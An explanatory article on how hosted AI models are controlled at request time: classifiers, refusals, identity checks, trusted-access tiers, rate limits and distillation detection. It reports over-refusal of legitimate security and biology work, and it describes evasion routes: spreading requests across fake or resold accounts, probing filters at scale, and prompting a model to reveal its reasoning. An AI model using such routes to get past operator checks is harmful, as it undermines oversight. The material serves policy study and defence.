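# Controls on requests to hosted AI models: filtering, rate limits, refusal and user privacy

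## How a request reaches a hosted model, and who can act on it

Controls on requests to hosted AI models are checks that the company running a model applies each time someone uses it. The company can look at who is asking, how much they have asked for recently and what the text contains, then decide whether to answer.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers, the companies that train models, publish their weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Most of the strongest models are instead hosted, which means their weights stay on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. People send text to these computers over a network, and the computers run the model on it and send back a reply. Each such call is an inference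 request, where inference means the use of a trained model. The operator is whoever runs the computers and answers the requests. Operators measure text in tokens, fragments that are typically a little shorter than a word.

The user types the question, but the operator's customer is usually the application builder, a firm that has written an app on top of the model and pays for the requests. Many builders put a gateway, which is software that handles traffic, between their apps and the models. A cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft may serve a developer's model on its own computers, in which case the host is the operator. A regulator doesn't handle requests but can make rules for the companies that do.

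### The path of one request

Suppose a technician opens a lab notebook app made by a small software firm and asks how to keep a bacterial culture alive over a long weekend.

The app may first send the question to a gateway. Cloudflare's gateway logs requests, counts tokens and cost, limits the number of requests, answers repeated questions from a stored copy without contacting any model, and switches to another model when the first one fails. F5's gateway can rewrite a request (by blacking out credit card numbers, for example), reject it, or attach a tag that determines which model receives it. The software firm sets these rules, and they take effect before the request reaches the operator, so the text the operator receives may differ slightly from what the technician typed.

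The request arrives with a key, a secret string that identifies an account. The operator looks up the account and checks which models it may use. The account belongs to the software firm, so the key does not identify the technician. OpenAI recommends but does not require that builders also send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, preferably a scrambled email address or internal ID to avoid sending personal information. Vercel's gateway has a field for this code, and Vercel suggests using a session number for people who have not signed in. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity by one unidentified user can lead to the whole organisation temporarily losing access. If the builder sends identifiers, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

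The operator next compares the account's recent traffic with its rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens per minute or per day. If the account is over the cap, the app gets an error and has to try again later. The operator can make this check without knowing what the text says.

The input classifier is the first control on the operator's side that depends on content. It is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that scores the question for signs of prohibited use. A question about bacteria may well score higher than one about spreadsheets. If the score is low, the request goes through. If it is high, the operator has several options short of closing the account:

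- **Delay.** OpenAI may hold back the reply while it runs further checks. If they pass, the text starts to appear; if they fail, none of it does. OpenAI tells users that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.
- **Refuse.** As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out for builders, a classifier refusal comes back as a normal response, marked as a refusal and usually with a category. The categories cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a remainder. Anthropic warns that beneficial life-science work can trigger the biology category, which is the technician's problem exactly.
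- **Downgrade.** The same request can go to a different, often less capable, model, and the response names the model that answered. In Claude's own apps Anthropic makes this switch automatically; builders who use the programming interface have to turn it on. After a switch, Anthropic's system sends later turns of that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. To do so it stores a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the conversation and not the text.

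A refused request still counts against the account's rate limit. Anthropic also charges for refused requests in three of the categories, including biology, to discourage people from probing the filter on a large scale.

If the question isn't blocked, the model generates a reply token by token. It may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. These refusals are ordinary text, and Anthropic lists them separately from the classifier's refusals, which are marked. A builder who counts only marked refusals will miss the ones the model writes.

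An output classifier reads the reply, which lets the operator see whether the model has actually written dangerous instructions. The operator could only guess this from the input check. Apps often display text while the model is still producing it, so the classifier may interrupt an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment. The steps therefore overlap, and the sequence given here is a simplification.

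Last, the operator records the request. The record must include at least the token counts, for billing, and may include the text. Hosted models are stateless, as Microsoft puts it, meaning that the model itself does not store prompts or replies, so the operator has to use some other system to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. Microsoft's system checks for recurring content or behaviour. If it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review, first by AI models and then by employees if necessary. Sanctions at this stage apply to accounts. An organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach OpenAI's high-risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

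If the software firm bought access through a cloud host, rather than from the developer as assumed so far, the host does the checking. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot access. A host may enforce the developer's rules as well as its own. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers violations of both Amazon's terms and the model developers' policies. When automated detection finds a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and may suspend a customer who does not reply. Hosts also add their own filters. *Beyond Training* (Samar Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls at this stage, gives the example of Google's cloud, which screens images sent to Anthropic's Claude for suspected child sexual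 abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's filtering. The technician could therefore ask the same model the same question and get an answer or a refusal depending on where the software firm bought access.

### When checks amount to governance

Controls on requests become a governance layer to the extent that decisions follow stated rules, someone is accountable for those decisions, and several operators can share the rules. A spam filter also inspects messages and rejects some of them, but it is not usually considered governance. Current practice meets the three conditions unevenly.

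Anthropic names its refusal categories, and OpenAI publishes the order in which warnings and suspensions follow one another. However, OpenAI does not give the score at which a request counts as high-risk in its warning process or on its cybersecurity page, and it reserves the right to change its criteria. Omitting the threshold may be justified, since publishing it would help people who want to stay just under it, but customers then cannot check whether the operator applied the rule correctly. Rules can also serve purposes other than public safety. Anthropic's category for work on competing AI models enforces a commercial term through the same system that stops requests about pathogens.

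The ways to challenge a restriction are less consistent. A customer who thinks OpenAI has wrongly limited its access over cybersecurity can ask support to restore it before the seven-day period ends. But in its rules for GPT-5, OpenAI tells builders that it cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier. If OpenAI blocked the technician in the example by mistake, she would have no OpenAI account from which to appeal, and the software firm could not get the block lifted either.

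Common rules are the weakest of the three. Ansari compared output filtering at four vendors and found four different designs. AWS sells a layer that customers configure, Anthropic filters on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free classifier that the builder must call separately, and Google lets customers adjust thresholds for four kinds of harm. A law that only told operators to filter outputs would mean something different at each vendor. The idea of treating firms that supply computing power as intermediaries for regulators predates these products, but it leaves open what the firms should all do.

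### Rules that attach to training

The best-known numerical rules for advanced AI apply at training, before any user sends a request. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26, as did a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report their largest training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, both above the EU threshold, and a reported figure of 3.3 × 10^24 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is below it.

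Training compute is easier to quantify than the other ingredients of a model, and it correlates with capability. For these reasons, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) endorses compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. But the filter gets less selective every year. The paper's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

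A more basic objection is that training is no longer the only stage at which more computation can make a model more capable. A model can also use more computation when it runs, by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10^24 operations is run with 10,000 times more computation and might then perform like a model trained with 10^27. Its training computation would still be below every threshold just mentioned, even though it performed like a model above all of them. The amount of extra computation in use that can substitute for a given increase in training (here, a factor of 10,000 for a factor of 1,000) will differ from task to task, but the objection holds as long as some such substitution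 is possible.

Ord suggests partly fixing this by keeping the high threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy computation when they are used. Ansari adds that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations would need about a ninth as many two years later, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

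Ansari goes further and calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is strictly right, since other factors also matter, but training compute is still informative, and Ansari would keep the thresholds as a preliminary screen. The thresholds cannot govern how a model is used after release. The operator of a hosted model is well placed to see the computation used in answering requests, which the thresholds leave out, because it already meters that computation. All four vendors in Ansari's survey report the tokens a model uses for reasoning separately from those in its visible answer.

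### Ansari's inventory

*Beyond Training*, dated September 2026, lists twenty mechanisms that rules for this stage could use. It sorts them by function, following a scheme from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier survey of controls built into chips and data centres. Monitoring produces evidence about what a system is doing, verification gives assurance that the evidence is true, and enforcement limits what the system does.

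Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness from 1 to 4. A rating of 1, "currently deployable", means the underlying technology is in commercial production at a major provider. A 2, "near-term", means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up. A 3 means five to ten years of research, and a 4 is "speculative". Ansari's rule is to choose the less favourable rating when in doubt between two. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms received a 1.

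| Function | Rated deployable | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (6) | Token counts per request; counts of cached and reasoning tokens; tracking of the region that served a request; account identity and request tracing | Classifying workloads by which parts of a model are active (near-term); energy use per request (speculative) |
| Verification (7) | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning traces | Proof from isolated hardware of what code ran (near-term); mathematical proofs that a stated model produced an output (research); a certificate for each output (research) |
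| Enforcement (7) | Access control per customer; output filtering; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for actions by AI agents; isolation of the tools a model uses; suspension and shutdown | None |

Every enforcement mechanism is in production, but most of the missing mechanisms are ones that would let an outsider confirm what an operator did. For example, an operator can refuse the technician's request today, but it has no comparable way to prove to a regulator which model handled the request.

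Ansari's "deployable" rating means that a product exists, but the product may be inaccurate, easy to evade or closed to independent checking. Account identity is rated deployable, although Ansari specifies that it falls short of the identity checks that financial regulators demand. Region tracking records where a request entered and how the operator routed it, but not which hardware ran it. Reports of capability tests count as deployable only as descriptions, since no vendor signs the results in a way that others could verify. According to Ansari's analysis of adversaries, the ratings hold for cooperative operators and for users of low to medium capability.

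Ansari based the ratings on the published documentation of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of May 2026, and confirmed by keyword that each feature appeared there, without reading every source in full. The AWS guide alone runs to about 4,800 pages. This method is enough to establish that a feature is offered, but not how well it works.

A second rater, an engineer with no earlier part in the paper, scored only seven of the twenty items, chosen at random, using written descriptions that Ansari supplied. The engineer's ratings matched Ansari's on five items and were one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning traces. Ansari kept the original ratings, having decided beforehand to revise only after larger disagreements. With the engineer's scores, the count would be thirteen. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement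 is perfect, was 0.74 with the weighting chosen in advance and 0.53 without weighting. A single changed rating would shift the weighted figure by about 0.13. The sample included rate limits and output filtering but not account identity, access control or suspension, so the ratings for those three rest on Ansari's judgement alone.

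## Controls on the account: identity checks, access tiers and rate limits

An operator can apply identity checks and rate limits without reading what the user typed. How well they work depends mostly on what the operator knows about the person behind the account.

### What an account check establishes

An ordinary account on a hosted model shows that someone controls an email address and a payment method. The operator can bill that person, warn them and close the account, but may not know their legal name or notice if they open another account with a different card.

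Banks have to do more under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They establish a customer's legal identity, usually from documents, and for a company they also find out who the owners are. They then keep monitoring the account, because a customer with valid documents may still launder money. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for KYC in biological AI, argues that identity checks and monitoring must be combined, because identity checks alone miss misuse that develops gradually and monitoring alone cannot show who was responsible. The proposed scheme verifies a researcher's identity and institution at entry, then screens outputs and looks for suspicious patterns over time. It relies on the vetting that research institutions already do through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. It would therefore suit the technician in the earlier example better if she works at a university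 than at a start-up with no biosafety committee.

Some operators of hosted models now ask for identity documents too. Anthropic accepts a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. According to its *Identity verification*, it does not accept photocopies, screenshots, student cards, employee badges or digital driving licences. Another company, Persona, collects the document and selfie and holds them on its own systems, while Anthropic sets the rules for their use and storage. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the consultancy Forrester expects such checks to deter some hackers and make it easier to link activity to a person. It also expects Anthropic to lose users who object to showing identification for simple searches, and to have trouble defending its appeals process as fair when so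 many people may appeal.

Checking an account holder's passport does not reveal why they want to use a model or who will use the account later. The check is even less informative when the account belongs to an application developer, because the requests come from the developer's users.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks entered AI policy as a proposal about renting chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that the US government should make cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. At the time, US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over a network, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting them.

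The scheme would apply to customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations, so they would need little new data. For customers above the threshold, they would collect identifying information, check for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Department of Commerce would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient.

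Egan and Heim preferred this to a blanket ban on Chinese access to US clouds. They thought a ban would push customers to other suppliers, where the US could no longer see what they were doing. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. In a footnote, they add that providers should also check that customers are legal entities because an AI system might one day try to rent computers for itself.

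Part of the idea became a draft rule in January 2024, when the US Department of Commerce proposed identity requirements for foreign customers of cloud companies. An executive order of October 2023 had directed the department to write them, and President Trump revoked that order a year after the proposal. The draft applied to people who rent computers but not to people who send questions to a hosted model. Egan and Heim had also left the use of models out of their proposal, though they noted that governments might want to oversee it later.

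Ansari argues that the case for using cloud companies as intermediaries applies to inference as well as training, since the same companies serve both kinds of customer. But nobody has worked out how the checks would work for inference. Training customers are large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, while inference requests are small and numerous, and software often generates them automatically.

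A training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations is roughly 50 billion times larger than a 1,000-token request to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. A language model performs about two operations per active weight for each token, so the request takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. A cloud company can identify the few customers who rent enough computing power for such a training run and spend weeks checking each one. But a request about a pathogen takes no more computation than a request about a recipe, so no computation threshold will identify the people worth checking.

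The effects on privacy also differ. Egan and Heim could say their scheme needed no privacy trade-off, because the cloud company already knew how much each customer used. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy. An operator that wants verified identities therefore has to choose between asking all users for identification and asking only those who want access to something sensitive. Most current programmes take the second approach.

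### Trusted access

Under trusted access, an operator gives vetted customers looser filtering, a stronger model, or both. Anthropic was doing this by hand in May 2025. It let some users use models without its usual classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security.

The need for identity checks grew as filters got stricter. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. The skill that lets a defender find and repair a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it, and a filter that checks only the text often cannot distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's.

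Approval can give a customer the same model with different filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable is open to the public and Mythos only to vetted customers. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For most work outside the risky areas, a customer would have little reason to apply for Mythos.

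#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. In June it added about 150 more. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that new members had to meet a set of security criteria. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not released the model to everyone because safeguards would have to be both strong and precise, and no developer it knew of had built any that were good enough.

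The group's access also depended on the US government. An order on foreign nationals took Mythos 5 offline in June. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) describes two weeks of negotiation before the Commerce Secretary let some of the group use it again.

By the time of the June expansion, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, without specifying their severity. The partners evidently used the model heavily, but the totals don't show how many of the flaws they would have found with an ordinary filtered model, so we can't judge the value of the special access from them.

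#### The Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of access for security professionals with three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms. All three tiers include the Mythos models but differ in which requests the safeguards allow.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised trial attacks, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised trial attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
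| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals must provide a photo ID, a description of their security work and possibly a selfie. Organisations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number. The higher tiers require evidence that the applicant does security work. For example, a testing firm can show a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability or membership of a recognised association of security teams. A smaller firm without such proof can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with recognised certificates, and can supply public information about its services and a recent report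 or client reference.

Certificates are weak evidence of a user's intentions, but they are hard to fake in bulk. Someone can invent a hundred email addresses in an afternoon, but cannot easily produce a hundred firms that are each a year old and have two certified testers.

Anthropic works with the US government to review each organisation for Specialized Access. A company that runs a power grid must still show that it is authorised to attack such systems in tests and that Red Team Access would not be enough. Former Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

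Approval also brings security duties, because anyone who steals an approved account gets its looser filters. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they may not use long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that the customer's software obtain short-lived credentials, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Organisations in the higher tiers must also run background checks and use devices they control. In those tiers, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

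Anthropic has tried to address the problem of users it doesn't know. Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A firm that wants to serve customers must apply again for each service, and at present it can do so only if those customers never direct the model or see its raw output. In a managed service, for instance, the firm's own staff run the model and send the customer a finished report, so the people Anthropic has approved still write the prompts. Nobody can yet build and sell a general security assistant under these terms.

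Anthropic offers a similar compromise. From August 2026, business customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. They could use the model for that one purpose without open-ended access.

The checks also apply when another company runs the model. Customers of Google's cloud, for example, apply to Anthropic, link their Google project to the application, and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Approval on one cloud does not automatically extend to all of a customer's other accounts.

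#### Biology programmes

The cybersecurity programme leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place. In August 2026, Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and researchers in these fields had to use the less capable Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through this program. A company that wants access for both security and biology work needs approval under both programmes.

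OpenAI relies more on institutions and contracts. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

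The application form in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limits customers to the activities described in their approved application, which may include vaccine development, genomics, public-health work and supervised teaching. The applicant also gives formal assurances on the organisation's behalf. The institution therefore does much of the checking, and it knows its own laboratories better than OpenAI does, but a competent scientist without an institution has no obvious way to get access.

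OpenAI also runs a programme for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, who had enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two programmes are similar.

### Documents, delays and retained data

LeMagIT, a French technology publication, described in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) how security specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in exchange for fewer filters. Some of them think that having fewer filters doesn't justify the surveillance.

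In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer who blogs as techtipsy describes asking Claude's coding tool to look for easy security improvements in a product he was responsible for. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He objects that applying for approval would mean handing over a passport or identity card, waiting several business days and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of success. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. He adds that criminals can avoid the application process by using models without safeguards.

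Part of the complaint is that a filter blocked too much. Anthropic says that patching known issues in one's own code needs no special approval, so the engineer should perhaps not have needed the programme at all. Waiting days to join a programme is also a poor remedy for a mistaken block that interrupts an afternoon's work. Anthropic seems to have shortened the wait. The October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set a target of seven business days for all applications, while the current target for Defense Access is two days. These are only targets, however, and Anthropic admits that it is behind on the Red Team reviews.

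Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can now keep it and join, but everyone else must let Anthropic retain their data. The complaint about retained data is therefore too broad, although it would once have been accurate. Under an earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations were not eligible if they had zero data retention, an agreement that the operator stores nothing after answering. Anthropic says it needs the records to monitor for harmful use and detect bad actors, the same argument that *Know Your Scientist* makes for combining identity with monitoring. The current rule leaves a newcomer with confidential code worse off than an established customer who has already negotiated an exemption.

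The programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support, so for now a Bedrock customer can join only if it has an exemption from retention. Anthropic plans a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage under their own control.

People who reach Claude through another company's product have had particular trouble. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps reported that Claude refused most prompts. Anthropic's application form referred the developer back to Cursor, which had no application process. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic has since opened the two lower tiers to users of other companies' products, but only where those companies support the programme.

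Applicants also depend on judgements they can't easily predict. Anthropic considers whether an organisation's work is defensive, whether its legal environment could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and keep using the public models in the meantime. These grounds are reasonable for a company worried about who might get its model, but they are much less definite than a list of documents. Two similar firms could get different answers, and neither could show that Anthropic had made a mistake.

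### How a rate limit works

Rate limits apply to everyone, vetted or not. The token bucket is a common algorithm for enforcing them. Its "tokens" are credits and are unrelated to fragments of text.

Each account has a bucket that can hold at most B credits. The operator adds credits at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. Every request uses one credit, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty gets an error. Over any period of length T, the account starts with at most B credits and gains at most rT more. It can't spend credits that it doesn't have, so

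requests in time T ≤ B + rT.

The size of the bucket sets the largest burst the operator will accept, and the refill rate sets the long-run speed. Suppose the bucket holds 50 credits and refills at 50 a minute. An account that has been idle can send 50 requests at once and another 50 over the next minute, for a total of 100 in a minute under a limit of "50 a minute". The operator can reduce this excess by using a smaller bucket. If the bucket holds only one credit, an account can send at most 51 requests in a minute.

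A simpler method is to count requests and reset the count at the start of each minute. But then a user can send 50 requests just before the reset and 50 just after it, for a total of 100 within two seconds. The 50-credit bucket would allow only 51 in those two seconds, because it would gain only one whole credit in that time.

A burst of requests adds little to the total an account can send in a day, which depends mostly on the per-minute limit. Anthropic's published limits have ranged from 50 requests a minute for a new paying account to 4,000 a minute in the highest standard tier, which allow about 72,000 and 5.76 million requests a day. Large customers need the higher limit for ordinary business, so an operator can't treat millions of requests alone as proof of abuse.

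These daily figures are upper limits, because operators also limit text tokens, using the same algorithm but counting each request by its length. If an account may send 30,000 text tokens a minute and its requests average 2,000 text tokens, it can make only 15 requests a minute, or 21,600 a day, even if its request limit is higher.

Subscriptions can also have weekly limits. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, customers can use up to half of their weekly usage on the Mythos and Fable models combined. Customers who reach this limit can buy more usage, which suggests that the limit is meant to manage cost and capacity more than to prevent harm.

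A rate limit does little to stop someone who wants one dangerous answer, because a single reply might be enough and even a limit of fifty requests a minute allows far more than a person can type. Rate limits are more useful against attacks that need many requests, such as trying thousands of slightly different prompts to find one that gets past a classifier.

### Many accounts and one customer

All of this assumes that each customer has one account. A customer who opens k accounts can send up to k(B + rT) without exceeding the operator's limit on any one account. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Ansari lists requests spread over such identities among the threats to controls at this stage.

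The strength of a rate limit therefore depends on the cost of one more account. To send 5.76 million requests in a day, someone could use one account in the highest tier or 80 in the lowest. If a new account costs $2 in phone numbers and payment cards, 80 cost $160. If each account requires a real person to show a passport and take a selfie, and that person charges $200, 80 cost $16,000. (Both prices are invented.) Halving the limit instead would double the number of accounts needed, but it would also slow down every honest customer in that tier.

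Operators can also look for connections between accounts. Eighty accounts that use the same payment card, for example, are fairly easy to link. Once an operator has linked them, it can apply one limit to all of them or close them together.

### Distillation as a test

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is a good test of these controls because it needs many outputs but no single request has to look dangerous. A laboratory that wants a better coding model can ask thousands of ordinary coding questions and train on the answers.

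In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an account could send in less than a quarter of an hour at 50 requests a minute. Some accounts no doubt sent far more than others, but with an average this low, the three companies could have collected everything without any account coming near its limit.

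Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it described laboratories buying access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One such network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Closing an account achieved little because the reseller could replace it.

Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In the DeepSeek campaign, accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their traffic. Prompts also helped reveal the campaigns, because many accounts sent similar ones aimed at the same few abilities. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, and they cover only the campaigns it detected.

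Smaller campaigns would be harder to detect by volume alone. In February 2026, Google reported one that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning. At 72,000 requests a day, a single account could send that many in a day and a half.

The strictest identity checks do not cover this traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for the most evidence from people who want help with exploits or pathogens, but someone who wants to copy a model's general abilities can use ordinary accounts. Asking every customer for a passport would make each false account more expensive, but it would also give the engineer's complaint to millions of people who have never had a request filtered. It would not stop resellers, who could pay real people to pass the check and then rent out their accounts.

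By September 2026, three US security agencies had taken up the companies' complaint in an advisory that accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

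The officials are right about the technique. Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But the defence doesn't address the false accounts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names presumably knows that the operator would refuse it service under its own name.

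Sources disagree about how much the copying matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If they are right, better account checks would slow these companies less than the official expects.

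## How classifiers decide which requests to block

An operator has to inspect the text of a request to judge what the customer is asking for. No staff could read millions of requests a day, so operators use the input and output classifiers, together called safety classifiers, to inspect most of the text.

### From a written policy to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic builds a classifier. The process starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed content, a classifier tends to block too much.

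Next, a language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions and answers for every category in the policy. Software translates and rewords these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Another model generates new attacks. The developers add a large pool of harmless conversations and train the classifier to tell harmful texts from harmless ones. If a new threat appears, they can edit the policy and generate new examples.

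The finished classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator acts on any text that scores above a threshold. Suppose the technician's question about keeping a bacterial culture alive scores 0.2, and a question about making a pathogen spread more easily scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the second question, while a threshold of 0.1 blocks both. An operator may choose the lower threshold to create a safety margin, meaning that it blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

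Developers have to choose the threshold themselves, because training does not determine it. Sharma and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier flags. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind weighted three error rates: 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed cyberattack requests and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. They reasoned that attacks are rare and that a filter should almost never interrupt ordinary users. The weights also mean that security professionals bear most of the wrongful blocks, which helps explain why they need trusted-access programmes.

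### Keyword rules, separate models, probes and trained refusal

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes very little compute, and anyone can see why it blocked a text. But it can block a toxicologist who uses many of the same words as a poisoner, and a poisoner who knows the list can choose other words.

A separate classifier model, usually a language model trained for this one task, can take context into account. It needs only the text, so a gateway or cloud host can put it in front of anyone's model, but it adds computation to every request. Some of these classifiers still react to individual words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models, which are ready-made safety classifiers, on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One of them, Granite, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. These percentages represent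 only about 2 and 12 flagged prompts, but two other guard models also flagged more prompts as the number of such words increased.

A probe reads the main model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the score for a token is

score = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. However, only the company running the model can read its activations.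 The software firm in the earlier example could not add its own probe to a hosted model, and a probe trained for one model does not fit another.

Finally, the model itself may have learned to refuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* counts this as a model-level safeguard, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards. The difference matters if someone else can retrain the model. Ansari points out that retraining can remove refusals, while controls outside the model may survive.

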